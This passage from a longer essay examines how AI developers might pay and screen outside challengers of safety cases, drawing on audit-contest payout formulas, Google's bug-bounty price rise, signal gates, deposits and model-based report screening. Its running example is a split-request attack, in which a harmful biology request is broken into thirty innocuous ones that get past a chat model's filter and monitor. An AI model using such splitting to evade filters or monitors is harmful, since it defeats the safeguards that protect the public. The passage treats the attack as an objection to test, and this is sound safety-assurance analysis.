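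Goodenough and his co-authors clearly don't endorse this use of the count. But I think their account leaves room for it, because they also describe confidence as a function of how many reasons for doubt people have identified and removed, and the count gives every reason the same weight. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. If the keypad example had combined untypical users and untypical conditions into a single doubt about untypical trials, the result would have been 4 out of 5, with the same gap in the evidence.

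Counting only the residual doubts doesn't solve the problem either. In the staff-hours example, staff who answer objections in order of arrival leave one open, while staff who start with the deep objection leave twenty open. If the developer had ignored the 90 trivial defeaters, its residual doubts would have risen from 2 to 92, even though the system would have been no less safe. Somebody has to read the list of open doubts and judge what each one means for the main conclusion.

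Other measures of confidence have the same difficulty. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, investigated a range of proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Later work on defeaters cites them for the warning that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but they think that trying to do so can improve the safety case because it makes people examine where their doubts lie. That is a good reason to attempt the exercise, but it doesn't show that the resulting number can be trusted.

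### Defeater hacking

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "defeater hacking" for the strategic omission, misclassification or selective inclusion of defeaters to make a safety case look robust. It warns that people may concentrate on low-impact issues and overlook systemic ones, until the analysis becomes a compliance exercise. Challengers who inflate the number of objections have a different motive, but they supply the material a developer would need for defeater hacking.

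Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. It records which part of the argument the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what the developer has done about it. Two entries are directly relevant to inflation. One is the rationale for raising or dismissing the defeater, which they consider essential for preventing frivolous challenges. The other is severity. They had noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work," and they want severity recorded so that readers can see why somebody thought a defeater significant.

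One of their two case studies is a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors makes the errors worse. The card rates the severity as moderate to high, because the problem delayed evasive action in two of eight test flights, and notes that some risk of missing an aircraft remains. A reader could tell from this card, but not from a bare count of defeaters, that this one matters more than a mislabelled chart.

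The second case study applies the cards to a circuit made of DNA. Together, the two case studies show that the cards can work for very different systems, but they don't test whether the cards prevent gaming. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work and acknowledge that defeater hacking remains a risk.

A developer might rate the split-request objection as a minor gap, arguing that the monitor provides a second layer of protection. Ayala and colleagues cite earlier research in which some organisations similarly asked outside security testers to lower the severity ratings of flaws the testers had found. The card would record the developer's reasoning, and an auditor who knew that the monitor counts only blocked requests could see that the reasoning was wrong. So the card is probably more useful for catching a bad dismissal afterwards than for preventing one.

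Filling in the cards also adds to the workload. If each card took the staff half an hour, the 61 objections in the example would need about 30 more hours, raising the total from 130 hours to about 160. The developer could ask challengers to fill in most of each card, but would still have to check what they wrote.

### Residual doubts and the order of work

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby judge a safety case by whether any remaining doubt would change its conclusion, not by how many objections the developer has resolved. Under this test, the developer could leave a dozen mislabelled charts for later, but could not release the model before examining the split-request objection, even if it had resolved all the others.

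Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* how a defeater can grow into a small argument that either confirms or refutes the doubt. A defeater can also have its own defeaters. For example, the developer might reply to the split-request objection that the thirty answers contain nothing beyond a school textbook, and a challenger could then doubt that reply. All of this stays in the safety case as a record for later reviewers. This makes a hurried answer easier to spot, because reviewers would see no evidence beneath an assertion such as "the monitor would probably notice the attacker."

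The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They recommended outside challengers and also tried to calculate confidence in the overall claim from confidence in its parts. For a fragment with just seven parts, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall. One of their methods multiplies the seven probabilities. The other adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7 per cent come to about 5 per cent.

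A calculation like this is harder to inflate with trivial objections than a count of defeaters. If a deep objection cut confidence in one of the seven parts to 50 per cent, the product would fall to about 48 per cent, and answering 90 trivial objections elsewhere could do almost nothing to restore it. But small doubts add up. If each of the twenty minor objections left open in the example lowered confidence by a tenth of a percentage point, together they would account for two of the five points of doubt that a 95 per cent target allows. So a developer can put off minor objections, but it shouldn't assume they are harmless however many there are.

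The weakness is that the probabilities for the individual parts are matters of judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, with language models as the experts. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But they expect figures as high as 99.3 per cent to be very hard to justify, particularly for claims about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

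Developers may not need precise figures to decide what to work on first. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether they threaten the logic of the argument, how likely they are to prove sound, and how much effort they would take to resolve. Suppose the split-request objection has an even chance of proving sound and would then reduce confidence by 47 points. The expected loss is about 24 points, so the 40-hour investigation addresses roughly 0.6 points per hour. A minor objection that is certain to be sound and reduces confidence by a tenth of a point addresses about 0.07 points per hour. The split-request objection should come first because its hourly figure is nearly nine times higher, and it would still come first if the guess about its impact were five times too high.

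However, the staff have to make that guess before the investigation starts. A challenger who files the idea as one paragraph gives them little to base it on, and they may spend several of the 40 hours before they can tell that the objection deserves the rest.

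## The case for paying by severity

People who favour severity weighting agree that a flat fee attracts many minor objections, but they blame this on paying the same amount for every flaw, not on paying for flaws at all. If a developer pays $500 for either a mislabelled chart or a fatal gap in the argument, challengers have reason to look for whichever is easier to find. The proposed remedy is to pay enough for serious flaws that an hour spent looking for them earns at least as much as an hour spent looking for trivial ones.

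If payments rose more steeply with severity, challengers would also take over some of the sorting from the developer's staff. If a demonstrated deep objection earned $64,000 and a bare suggestion earned very little, a challenger with the split-request idea would have good reason to run the experiment instead of leaving it to the staff. The staff would then have more evidence when deciding what to read first. The developer also wouldn't have to ban minor objections or decide in advance which challengers deserve a hearing.

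### How audit contests set their prices

The contest platforms Code4rena and CodeHawks both published exact formulas for this. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives each finding a number of shares in the prize pot. If *n* people submit the same flaw, each of them gets

high severity: 10 × 0.85^(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

medium severity: 3 × 0.85^(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

CodeHawks' *Payouts* uses the same structure but replaces 10 and 3 with 5 and 1, and 0.85 with 0.9. The table leaves out bonuses.

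| People who found the flaw | Code4rena, high | Code4rena, medium | CodeHawks, high | CodeHawks, medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Dividing by *n* splits the shares between the finders, and the other factor shrinks the total as more people report the flaw. This stops anyone from profiting by filing one flaw under several names. On Code4rena, two accounts reporting the same high-severity flaw would get 8.5 shares between them, while one account would get 10.

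On Code4rena, each of three people who found the same high-severity flaw earned about 2.4 shares before any bonus, less than someone who alone found a medium-severity one. On CodeHawks, this reversal requires a fourth finder. Code4rena also gave a 30 per cent bonus to the submission that its judge selected for the final report. A lone finder got the bonus automatically, so a unique medium-severity flaw was worth 3.9 shares, while one of the three finders of the high-severity flaw got 3.1 and the other two got 2.4 each.

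There is a decent argument for paying less for a flaw that more people found, even in a scheme that claims to pay for severity. A flaw that three people found was probably easier to find, and the project would have heard about it without the third. The number of finders is therefore a rough measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Code4rena gave it a lot of weight. In one of its sample payouts, the only finder of a high-severity flaw received about $4,800, while nineteen people found another, and those with full credit received $17 each.

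Sharing the reward among challengers who find the same flaw also reduces the pressure to file first. In a contest, a challenger who finishes the day after a rival still gets paid, though each gets less than half of what a lone finder would.

An example from CodeHawks shows how severity weights can give a larger reward to someone who finds fewer flaws. Three people divide a pot of $30,000. One finds one high-severity flaw and three medium ones, and receives $5,490. Another receives more than twice as much, $11,850, for finding two high-severity flaws and one medium one.

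Code4rena's rules also let the judge give 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the usual shares to someone who spotted a flaw but missed its worst consequence. A similar rule could suit safety cases. In the invented case, a challenger who reported the twelve repeated requests might earn a quarter of the full fee if someone else showed that the same script had produced all 1,000 requests from forty templates. Both would then have a reason to ask what a small flaw means. Code4rena also encouraged volume by setting aside a tenth of the pot for whoever found the most valid flaws, although it counted high-severity ones more heavily. Another tenth went to whoever found the most flaws that few others had found.

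Code4rena's formula is now probably of historical interest. ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026) reports that the platform announced its closure on 13 May 2026, and bitbank's *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表* reported that it planned to stop late in the second quarter, after finishing the contests already running. According to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026), the security company Immunefi was taking on Code4rena's clients and researchers.

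The closure is weak evidence about whether severity weighting works, because a platform can close for many reasons and contests have continued on other platforms. Cyfrin's *CodeHawks* still invites researchers to join contests. Sherlock, another platform, lists a finished contest from April 2026 with a prize pot of 519,000 in a dollar-linked token.

### Ten to three, and the shared pot

The ratio of 10 to 3 is far below the 128 to 1 that the deep objection needed in the earlier example. If the minor objection earned 3 shares, the deep one would have to earn 384.

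That comparison is a little unfair, because no contest judge would call the twelve repeated requests a medium-severity flaw. CodeHawks reserves "high" for flaws that put funds directly or nearly directly at risk, and "medium" for those that put funds indirectly at risk or disrupt how the software works. A medium flaw is more like an objection that weakens one subclaim without bringing down the top claim, such as evidence that the twenty employees gave up sooner than real attackers would. Suppose this objection takes 16 hours and succeeds half the time, so a challenger spends 32 hours per success. The deep objection takes 320 hours per success, so it would have to pay ten times as much to be equally worthwhile. Code4rena's ratio is a third of that and CodeHawks' is half.

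Bug bounties show that much steeper price lists are possible. Rewards under OpenAI's security rules of late 2025 ranged from $200 to $20,000, or 100 to 1. Google's main list now ranges from $200 to $101,010, or about 505 to 1. A ratio of 128 to 1 and a fee of $64,000 are therefore within the range that bug bounties already offer.

A second difficulty with contests is that high and medium findings draw on the same pot. Suppose the pot is $100,000 and a contest turns up one high-severity flaw and ten medium ones, each found by one person. Leaving bonuses aside, there are 40 shares, so the high-severity flaw earns $25,000 and each medium one $7,500. If challengers find forty medium flaws instead, there are 130 shares, and the high-severity flaw earns only $7,692. The ratio is still 10 to 3, but the payment for the high-severity flaw has fallen by more than two thirds because other people filed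 more. Inflation here costs the project no extra prize money, but it reduces what the person who found the most important flaw earns.

HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules*, from another contest platform, avoids this by giving each level of severity its own pot. Critical flaws share 40 per cent of the money, high ones 30 per cent and medium ones 15 per cent. With $100,000 in total, a single critical flaw would earn $40,000 however many medium ones were found. The payment for each medium flaw would fall automatically as more were found, from $1,500 if there were ten to $375 if there were forty, when the critical flaw would earn about 107 times as much as a medium one.

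The drawback is that the price of each flaw depends on what everyone else finds. If challengers found twenty critical flaws and only one medium one, each critical flaw would earn $2,000 and the medium one $15,000. This is unlikely in a safety case, where deep objections should be rare. But a challenger still couldn't know in advance what eighty hours of work might earn, and a fixed fee for each level of severity would be easier to plan around.

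### Who finds what in a contest

Severity weighting makes more sense if some people can find serious flaws that others miss. Contest data support this fairly well.

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* analysed about three years of Code4rena reports. For each contest, it identified the smallest group of participants whose combined findings included every flaw found. The number of participants credited with findings almost doubled over the period, but the size of this group stayed about the same. A project could therefore have paid far fewer people for the same findings if it had known whom to pick, but nobody can identify the group until the contest is over.

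Consensys Diligence also ranked participants by their results and looked at the top ten. On average, the flaws that one of these people found and nobody else did made up 8.9 per cent of a contest's total value, counting a high-severity flaw as 9, a medium one as 3 and any other as 1. That is a large share for one person among dozens, but it is probably an overestimate, because the average leaves out contests in which the person found nothing and the ranking is based on the same contests as the average.

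Payouts can be even more concentrated. Runtime Verification (2024) describes a Code4rena contest for zkSync, a cryptocurrency network, in which one auditor won over $500,000 of a $1.1 million pot.

When Consensys Diligence removed the most skilled participants from the data, the rest still covered a good part of the value, and adding more people generally added findings. But it concluded that Code4rena kept paying for participants well past the point where they added much.

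The weights didn't make serious flaws common, either. According to API Evangelist's *Code4rena*, the platform's contests produced 26,898 findings over five years, of which 1,607 (6 per cent) were of high severity. It is impossible to say whether that is a success without knowing what the same people would have filed for a flat fee. Consensys Diligence suspected that the formula still overvalued low- and medium-severity findings, because in its experience developers took no interest in them. But it also thought that fixing them might sometimes improve the code significantly, and it didn't test either idea.

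### Google's price rise

The best evidence that people respond to relative prices is still Wang and colleagues' study of Google's July 2024 increase in bounties. The company's main bounty programme had hardly changed its rewards since 2013. The increase roughly tripled the top reward but left the maximum for the least important systems at $5,000, although a few of the smallest rewards in that group rose from $100 to $200.

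The main data cover 957 bugs that 487 researchers found between January 2023 and December 2024. The comparison data cover another 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software, which had kept similar rewards since 2022. Wang and colleagues left out bugs connected with special grants and events to study the ordinary response to the price list.

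They measured that response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means a 50 per cent rise in rewards goes with 50 per cent more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
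| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

A bug's tier depends on which system it affects, and its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". The intervals are very wide because the counts are small. The published averages and shares imply about six top-tier bugs in the eighteen months before the change and about twenty in the six months after it. Google received 27 high-merit bugs in those eighteen months and 28 in the following six.

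The comparison programmes saw no significant increase in any type of bug, which makes it less likely that bug hunters everywhere had become more productive. Wang and colleagues also fitted one trend to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. Top-tier bugs jumped by 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. High-merit bugs jumped by more, but the evidence was just short of the usual standard. The jump for all bugs together was about 10 a month, with an interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. So there is reasonable evidence that the new prices brought in more top-tier bugs and weak evidence that they raised the total. Excluding bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40 per cent of the main programme's bugs, removes the increase in the total but not the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs.

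The last row of the table gives this position less support. Severity reflects the depth of an objection better than tier does, and the number of bugs of high or critical severity rose by only 55 per cent while their average reward more than tripled. The share of bugs that reviewers rated critical hardly changed.

The new prices didn't drive out small flaws either. The share of bugs in the lowest tier didn't fall, and low-severity bugs rose from about 2 per cent of the total to about 5 per cent. The middle tier's share fell from about 29 per cent to 14 per cent, even though Google had raised that tier's rewards too, in one category from $31,337 to $75,000. Researchers seem to have moved from middle-tier targets to the best-paid ones, while those finding minor flaws carried on. Part of the shift between tiers might also reflect labelling, because Google's old price list grouped its systems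 differently.

For a safety case, this suggests that a high fee for deep objections would attract more effort but leave the number of minor objections about the same. To reduce that number, the developer would also have to cut the fee for minor objections.

The source of the extra effort matters. At Google, the share of top-tier and high-merit bugs found by people already in the programme went up. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Few of this group had come from other Google programmes. They may have been more skilled, worked harder because the pay was better, or come from other companies' bounties. If most came from other companies' bounties, Google's gain was partly a loss for those companies. This could be a serious problem for AI, where few people can judge whether thirty biology answers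 add up to a weapon. A developer that doubled its fee might get a better review by drawing those people away from a rival's safety case.

The improvement was also expensive. Multiplying the monthly number of bugs by the average reward gives monthly spending of roughly $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. If Google wanted only the three extra top-tier bugs a month, each cost it about $49,000. The figure is that high because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway.

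The study cannot show what happened to bad reports, because it counts only unique bugs that Google's engineers had confirmed as vulnerabilities. Most reports never lead to one, and false and trivial submissions could have doubled without appearing in the data. The number of newcomers is indirect evidence that they didn't. Wang and colleagues counted anyone who submitted a first report, valid or not, as a newcomer, and most newcomers never find a real bug. If higher rewards had attracted many inexperienced people, this number should have risen, but for six months it didn't. People already in the programme might still have sent more bad reports than before.

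The later figures are harder to interpret. The total and the number of newcomers kept rising up to September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs declined later in the year. The researchers may have found most of the easier ones by then. Other companies had also raised their rewards, and AI tools had made it easier both to find bugs and to write worthless reports. Google had opened its abuse programme to reports about its AI products, which produced most of that year's extra high-merit bugs in the comparison programmes, so new targets may attract good work as effectively as new reward levels do.

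### Paying only above a threshold

The most extreme form of severity weighting pays nothing for minor objections, and several schemes come close to this. HackenProof pays nothing for low-severity or informational issues, although it sets aside 5 per cent of the money for efficiency savings and good practice. CodeHawks stopped accepting informational findings in August 2023 and pays for low-severity findings from a much smaller pot.

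Code4rena applied a severity threshold to the whole contest. Under its standard terms, a client got back 96 per cent of the prize money if nobody found a high- or medium-severity flaw, and the other 4 per cent went to minor findings (Tong, *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*). Some clients preferred a partial refund if participants found medium flaws but no high ones, according to Tong, whose company Zellic owned the platform.

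A threshold is appealing for a safety case because challengers would have no financial reason to report sixty mislabelled charts, and the developer would pay a large sum only when it had learned something important. In the earlier example, a threshold would eliminate the $30,000 in fees for sixty minor objections and most of the 90 staff hours.

Cutting the minor fee removes the temptation to look for minor flaws instead, but it doesn't make the deep objection any cheaper. A challenger who can earn $200 an hour elsewhere, perhaps on another company's bounty, still needs $64,000 to pursue it.

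The developer would also lose anything it could have learned from small flaws, such as the script behind the twelve repeated requests. Partial credit of the kind Code4rena gave would help. The developer could pay nothing for the repeats themselves but promise a share of the larger fee if they led to something serious.

A high threshold fee also makes false claims more attractive. A careless objection takes 15 minutes to file, so it has to earn $50 on average to match $200 an hour. That requires a 1 in 10 chance of acceptance at a flat fee of $500, but only 1 in 1,280 at $64,000. A challenger could file hundreds of confident claims that the whole safety case fails and need only one tired reviewer to agree. Staff would also have to take each claim more seriously than a complaint about a chart, because it might be true.

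Triage is the weakest point in the case for relying on price alone. The more a developer pays for depth, the more accurate its triage has to be, and Google's experience doesn't show how accurate triage is because the study leaves out rejected reports. A severity threshold also gives challengers whose objections fall just below it a strong reason to exaggerate.

### A price list for a safety argument

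OpenAI uses graded fees and, in its universal jailbreak offer, something close to threshold pay. But like the other AI bounties described earlier, its programmes pay people for what they can make a product do, so a challenger couldn't collect a fee for showing that a test proves less than the company thinks.

A developer pricing objections to an argument would need a different list. For the invented chat model, it might pay nothing for a correction that leaves both subclaims supported, $6,400 for an objection that removes the support for one subclaim but leaves the top claim supported, and $64,000 for one that leaves the top claim without support. Reporting the twelve repeated requests would earn nothing, and the split-request objection would earn $64,000.

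A price list for safety cases would have to combine the part of the case an objection attacks with the type of flaw it identifies, much as Google's list combines the system affected with the type of flaw. Google's tiers suggest a simpler rule, which is to price by the part attacked. Challengers would then know before they started which parts paid best, and the strongest response in Google's data was to a price that depended partly on where the flaw was. But the part attacked doesn't reliably show how deep an objection goes. The twelve repeats and the split-request objection all concern the filter's test, and only the split-request objection matters.

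Even with a good list, challengers would face a risk that bug hunters rarely do, because an objection's depth depends on what else supports the case. Suppose a challenger spends eighty hours demonstrating the split-request attack, and the developer then reveals an unpublished test showing that the model is too weak at biology for its answers to be useful. The objection is just as sound, but it drops from the $64,000 level to the $6,400 level, or to nothing. At $6,400 and a one-in-four chance of success, the search would have paid an average of $20 an hour.

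The developer could reduce this risk by promising to base the payment for each objection on the safety case as it stood when the challenger filed the objection. The developer would then sometimes pay the full fee for a flaw that later turned out to be harmless. It would also have to show challengers the whole argument before they started, including parts it might prefer to keep confidential for security reasons.

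## The case for capping and screening submissions

Higher fees for serious flaws give challengers a reason to look for them, but don't limit how many minor objections they file. Google received no fewer reports of minor bugs after it raised its rewards. In the earlier example, each minor objection takes an hour and a half of the developer's staff time, and the challenger who files it pays nothing for that time. People who favour capping and screening think a developer should ration its staff's time, because it can find more money for fees much more easily than it can find another person who understands its safety case.

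### One bundle of minor objections per person

The contest platform Code4rena made each participant put all their minor findings into one document. Under its *Judging criteria*, as posted in 2024, these documents shared a fixed 4 per cent of the prize money, and judges graded them against one another. Judges could also lower the grade of anyone who had submitted a minor finding as a medium or high one in the hope of a larger payout.

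Suppose the developer of the invented chat model offers $100,000 in total, and five challengers find the sixty minor objections between them. At $500 each, the objections would cost $30,000. Under the 4 per cent rule, they would cost $4,000, and so would six hundred. A challenger who has already listed ten mislabelled charts gains little by adding an eleventh. This suits the developer, because the first few minor objections are the most useful to it. The staff also receive five documents instead of sixty. If they take three hours to read and grade each of the five and leave the corrections until after the release, they spend 15 hours before the release instead of 90.

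Code4rena changed how it paid for these reports several times. Its *Historical info* includes an earlier contest in which nine of them shared 10 per cent of a $50,000 pot. Under its last rules, it paid for only the three best reports, and the others counted only towards their authors' accuracy scores. The platform was due to close by mid-2026, so these rules are presumably no longer in force.

A cap can also fail when nobody finds anything serious. In many Code4rena contests before 2025, the main pot then went to participants who had reported only minor flaws, and in one sample payout the best of them received $18,342. These participants therefore gained if everyone else missed the serious flaws. Refunding the main pot to the client, as Code4rena later did, avoids this.

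CodeHawks banned informational findings in August 2023, and the ban still stood in September 2025. Its *What is a finding?* defines these as matters such as code style and incorrect comments. CodeHawks also runs an automated tool at the start of each contest and doesn't pay for anything the tool finds. Code4rena did much the same with an AI auditor called V12. According to its *Submission guidelines*, Code4rena usually published V12's findings within the first two days and treated them as already known.

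A developer could easily copy this by having a script and a language model check its safety case for repeated test requests, missing dates and faulty arithmetic, then publishing the results and refusing to pay for anything on the list. The code-hosting company GitHub has chosen a gentler version for its bug bounty. In *Raising the bar*, it announces that it will give branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but don't show significant security impact.

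### Limits on numbers

Under its *Submission limits*, Code4rena capped how many findings a participant could file in each contest. The cap depended on the participant's "signal", a score for the quality of their past submissions, and was tightest for people with a low score or none. Code4rena wanted to discourage spam and get newer participants to concentrate on their most serious findings.

A cap on submissions encourages challengers to look for serious flaws only if the fee for finding them is high enough. Suppose each challenger may file just one objection, and every accepted objection earns a flat fee of $500. A minor objection with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance would earn $400 on average, while a deep search with a 25 per cent chance of success would earn only $125. A cap on its own therefore leads challengers to file whatever is most likely to be accepted, which is usually a minor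 objection.

The cap works much better when combined with severity weighting. A challenger who has no other paid work will then compare objections by total payout rather than hourly rate. For that challenger, a deep objection has to pay only $1,600 to match a minor one, which is 3.2 times the minor payout instead of 128 times. Challengers who can earn $200 an hour elsewhere will still want $64,000 for a deep objection. The developer also has to know who is filing, or a challenger can get around the cap by opening a second account.

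### Entry by track record

The bounty platform HackerOne lets companies set a minimum signal score for hunters. According to its current guide, *Signal Requirements*, the minimum can be anything from −1.0 to 7.0, and scores are based on the past 365 days. The usual setting of 0.0 excludes hunters with a negative score, and only a minority of active hunters score above 3.0. Hunters below a company's minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes that would otherwise exclude them. They get all three back when a company confirms or fixes a flaw they reported. If they use all three without success, they have to wait 90 days.

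The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, set its minimum HackerOne Signal score at 1.0 after receiving more than thirty reports between mid-December and mid-January. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) said at first that newcomers could still submit reports as usual. The project ended that exception on 19 February, and people without a score now have to contact its security team on Slack.

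HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) gives before-and-after figures for earlier measures of this kind. It compares reports from before the platform introduced reputation scores, after it introduced them, and after it also limited how many reports bug hunters with low scores could file.

| | Led to a fix | Not fixed, or duplicate of a fixed bug | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
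| Before | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| With reputation scores | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With scores and rate limits | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The number of reports companies read for each one that led to a fix fell from about seven to just over four. Most of the improvement came after the scores were introduced but before the rate limits were. But HackerOne had no comparison group, and other things may have changed as the platform grew. Invitation-only programmes did better still, with 85 per cent of reports in the first two columns, compared with 53 per cent in public programmes. Much of that gap probably reflects who gets invited.

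The effect of the signal requirement is less clear. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite HackerOne as reporting that the share of invalid reports fell from 54 per cent to around 25 per cent, and attribute the fall to the requirement and an updated rate limiter. But HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, which announced both tools, puts the share at 28 per cent before either could have had any effect, and credits earlier measures with cutting the noise by about half. So most of the fall seems to have come before the signal requirement.

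The announcement gives a good argument for a gate. Ten per cent of hackers were producing half of the remaining noise, so a company could get rid of much of it by restricting fairly few people. None of these figures show how many serious flaws went unreported because of the gate.

Accuracy rules can also encourage minor objections. CodeHawks disqualifies anyone whose findings are more than 85 per cent invalid. The careless challenger in the earlier example, who files 320 objections with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, would almost certainly lose the whole $8,000. But a challenger who has filed 40 minor objections, 32 of them successfully, could add 260 careless ones and still expect 45 valid objections out of 300, or exactly 15 per cent, the minimum the rule allows. Someone who files a single deep objection and has it rejected has an accuracy of zero.

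### Why hunters don't check their reports

Accuracy rules mainly target false reports. Laszka and colleagues built an economic model in 2016 to explain why bounties attract so many of them. In the model, a hunter spends some time looking for possible flaws and some time checking whether they are real, then reports every possible flaw that passes the check or was never checked.

hunter's gain = *b* × valid reports − *W* × (hours searching + hours checking)

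The hunter earns a bounty *b* for each valid report, and an hour of the hunter's time is worth *W*. Checking reports before submitting them takes time but adds no valid ones, because the hunter would have reported the real flaws anyway, so the hunter does no checking.

Suppose a challenger has 100 suspected flaws in a safety case, 20 of them real. Filing all 100 earns 20 fees. If the challenger checked half of them first, they would discard about 40 false ones and still earn 20 fees. If the developer's staff spend half an hour rejecting each false flaw, the checking would save them 20 hours but earn the challenger nothing extra.

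Laszka's team compared three remedies, including an accuracy threshold and a limit on the number of reports. The threshold admits only hunters with a high enough share of valid reports. If it were 50 per cent, the challenger would have to check 75 of the 100 suspected flaws and discard about 60, so that 20 of the 40 left were real. A limit of 40 reports would require the same amount of checking, but a limit of 15 would exclude some of the real flaws and give the challenger less reason to look for them.

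The third remedy is what they call a validation reward, though in the version they analysed it is a deduction for each invalid report. If the deduction is $10 and four out of five suspected flaws are false, checking one before reporting it saves the challenger $8 on average. The challenger will therefore check a suspected flaw if doing so takes less than $8 worth of time.

They then put numbers into the model and calculated how much each policy would improve the organisation's net benefit from its bounty.

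| Policy | All hunters good at checking | Some good, some poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group of hunters because each can respond differently. Good checkers check a lot, while poor ones check less and accept more deductions. A threshold, by contrast, holds everyone to the same standard. The limit on reports was the hardest policy to set, and too strict a limit could leave the organisation worse off than no limit. None of the policies helped if the bounty was too low.

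The percentages depend on assumptions rather than data, such as that only one suspected flaw in five is real and that a valid report is worth ten times what it costs to process. Laszka and colleagues tried other reasonable values and got similar patterns. A more important limitation for safety cases is that the model gives every valid report the same value, so it can't show whether a policy brings in deep objections or minor ones. It also assumes that a hunter who checks a flaw knows whether the organisation will accept it. This is often true of software bugs, but a challenger can be certain that a test proves less than the developer thinks and still fail to persuade the developer.

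### Deposits

A deposit that challengers lose on rejection works much like the deduction, except that they need the money up front. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal by Schechter to make testers pay the cost of processing their reports. They thought this would deter many hackers, and wrote that nobody had adopted it. Code4rena's *Bounties* later came close to it by requiring a deposit of 25 USDC, a currency tied to the dollar, with each report of a high or critical flaw. Code4rena returned the deposit if the flaw was valid or the client decided not to fix it, and kept the deposit if the report was invalid or spam.

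This is about the right amount for a fee of $500. A careless objection with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance earns an average of $25. The challenger loses the deposit, *D*, the other 95 per cent of the time, so careless filing breaks even when

0.95 × *D* = 0.05 × $500

which gives a deposit of $26.32. Anything higher makes careless filing unprofitable, even for someone who has a language model write the objections and spends almost no time on them. It hardly affects minor objections. With an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a minor objection would still bring in about $395 on average, compared with $400 before.

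Higher fees require higher deposits. If the developer pays $64,000 for a deep objection and a careless claim has a 5 per cent chance of winning it, the deposit has to be about $3,370 to cancel the expected gain. A deposit of $25 would deter only people who thought their chances were worse than about 1 in 2,560. Some of the best challengers, such as doctoral students, may not have $3,370 to risk on a developer's judgement.

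Deposits can also deter deep objections, even when the sums are small. Suppose the fee is a flat $500 and the developer sets the deposit at $100. Someone who corrects a spelling error has perhaps a 98 per cent chance of acceptance and gains $488 on average. Someone who has found a sound deep objection, but expects the developer to concede only one such point in ten, would lose an average of $40 by filing it. The deposit discourages any objection the developer is likely to reject, including sound ones it doesn't want to concede. A developer that keeps the deposits also profits from each rejection.

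Returning the deposit for any reasonable objection, even one that earns no fee, would remove most of this problem. Code4rena's refund for flaws that clients chose not to fix is a step in that direction. An independent appeal would help too. Under Code4rena's early 2025 rules, participants had to deposit another $400 to appeal a rejection. If the appeal succeeded, Code4rena returned the money and charged the client $400. The 2026 rules still allowed appeals but didn't include the charge to the client.

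Requiring proof also shifts the work of checking to challengers, with a similar drawback. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it says "this could lead to…" without showing that it does. Code4rena required more proof for more valuable findings, and considered the proof insufficient if a judge had to do extra research to confirm it. A challenger could meet this standard by carrying out the split-request attack, but someone with an undercutting objection often has no attack to carry out.

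### Automated screening

A developer could have software reject the worst submissions instead of charging challengers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested how well language models can do this. They collected 9,942 published reports from 316 HackerOne programmes and asked models to predict which reports companies had accepted (8,542) and which they had rejected (1,400). They also trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on four fifths of the reports and tested all the models on the rest.

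The study sorted companies' reasons for rejecting reports in one category, information disclosure, which covers data leaks. Some reports described something nobody could reproduce or a system outside the programme's scope. Others were true but described harmless data, a risk too small to act on, or a design trade-off the company had already accepted. The study's "invalid" reports therefore include many about minor flaws as well as false ones.

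For the last row of the table, GPT-5 received up to three similar past reports and, for any the company had rejected, the reason why. This test covered only the information disclosure category.

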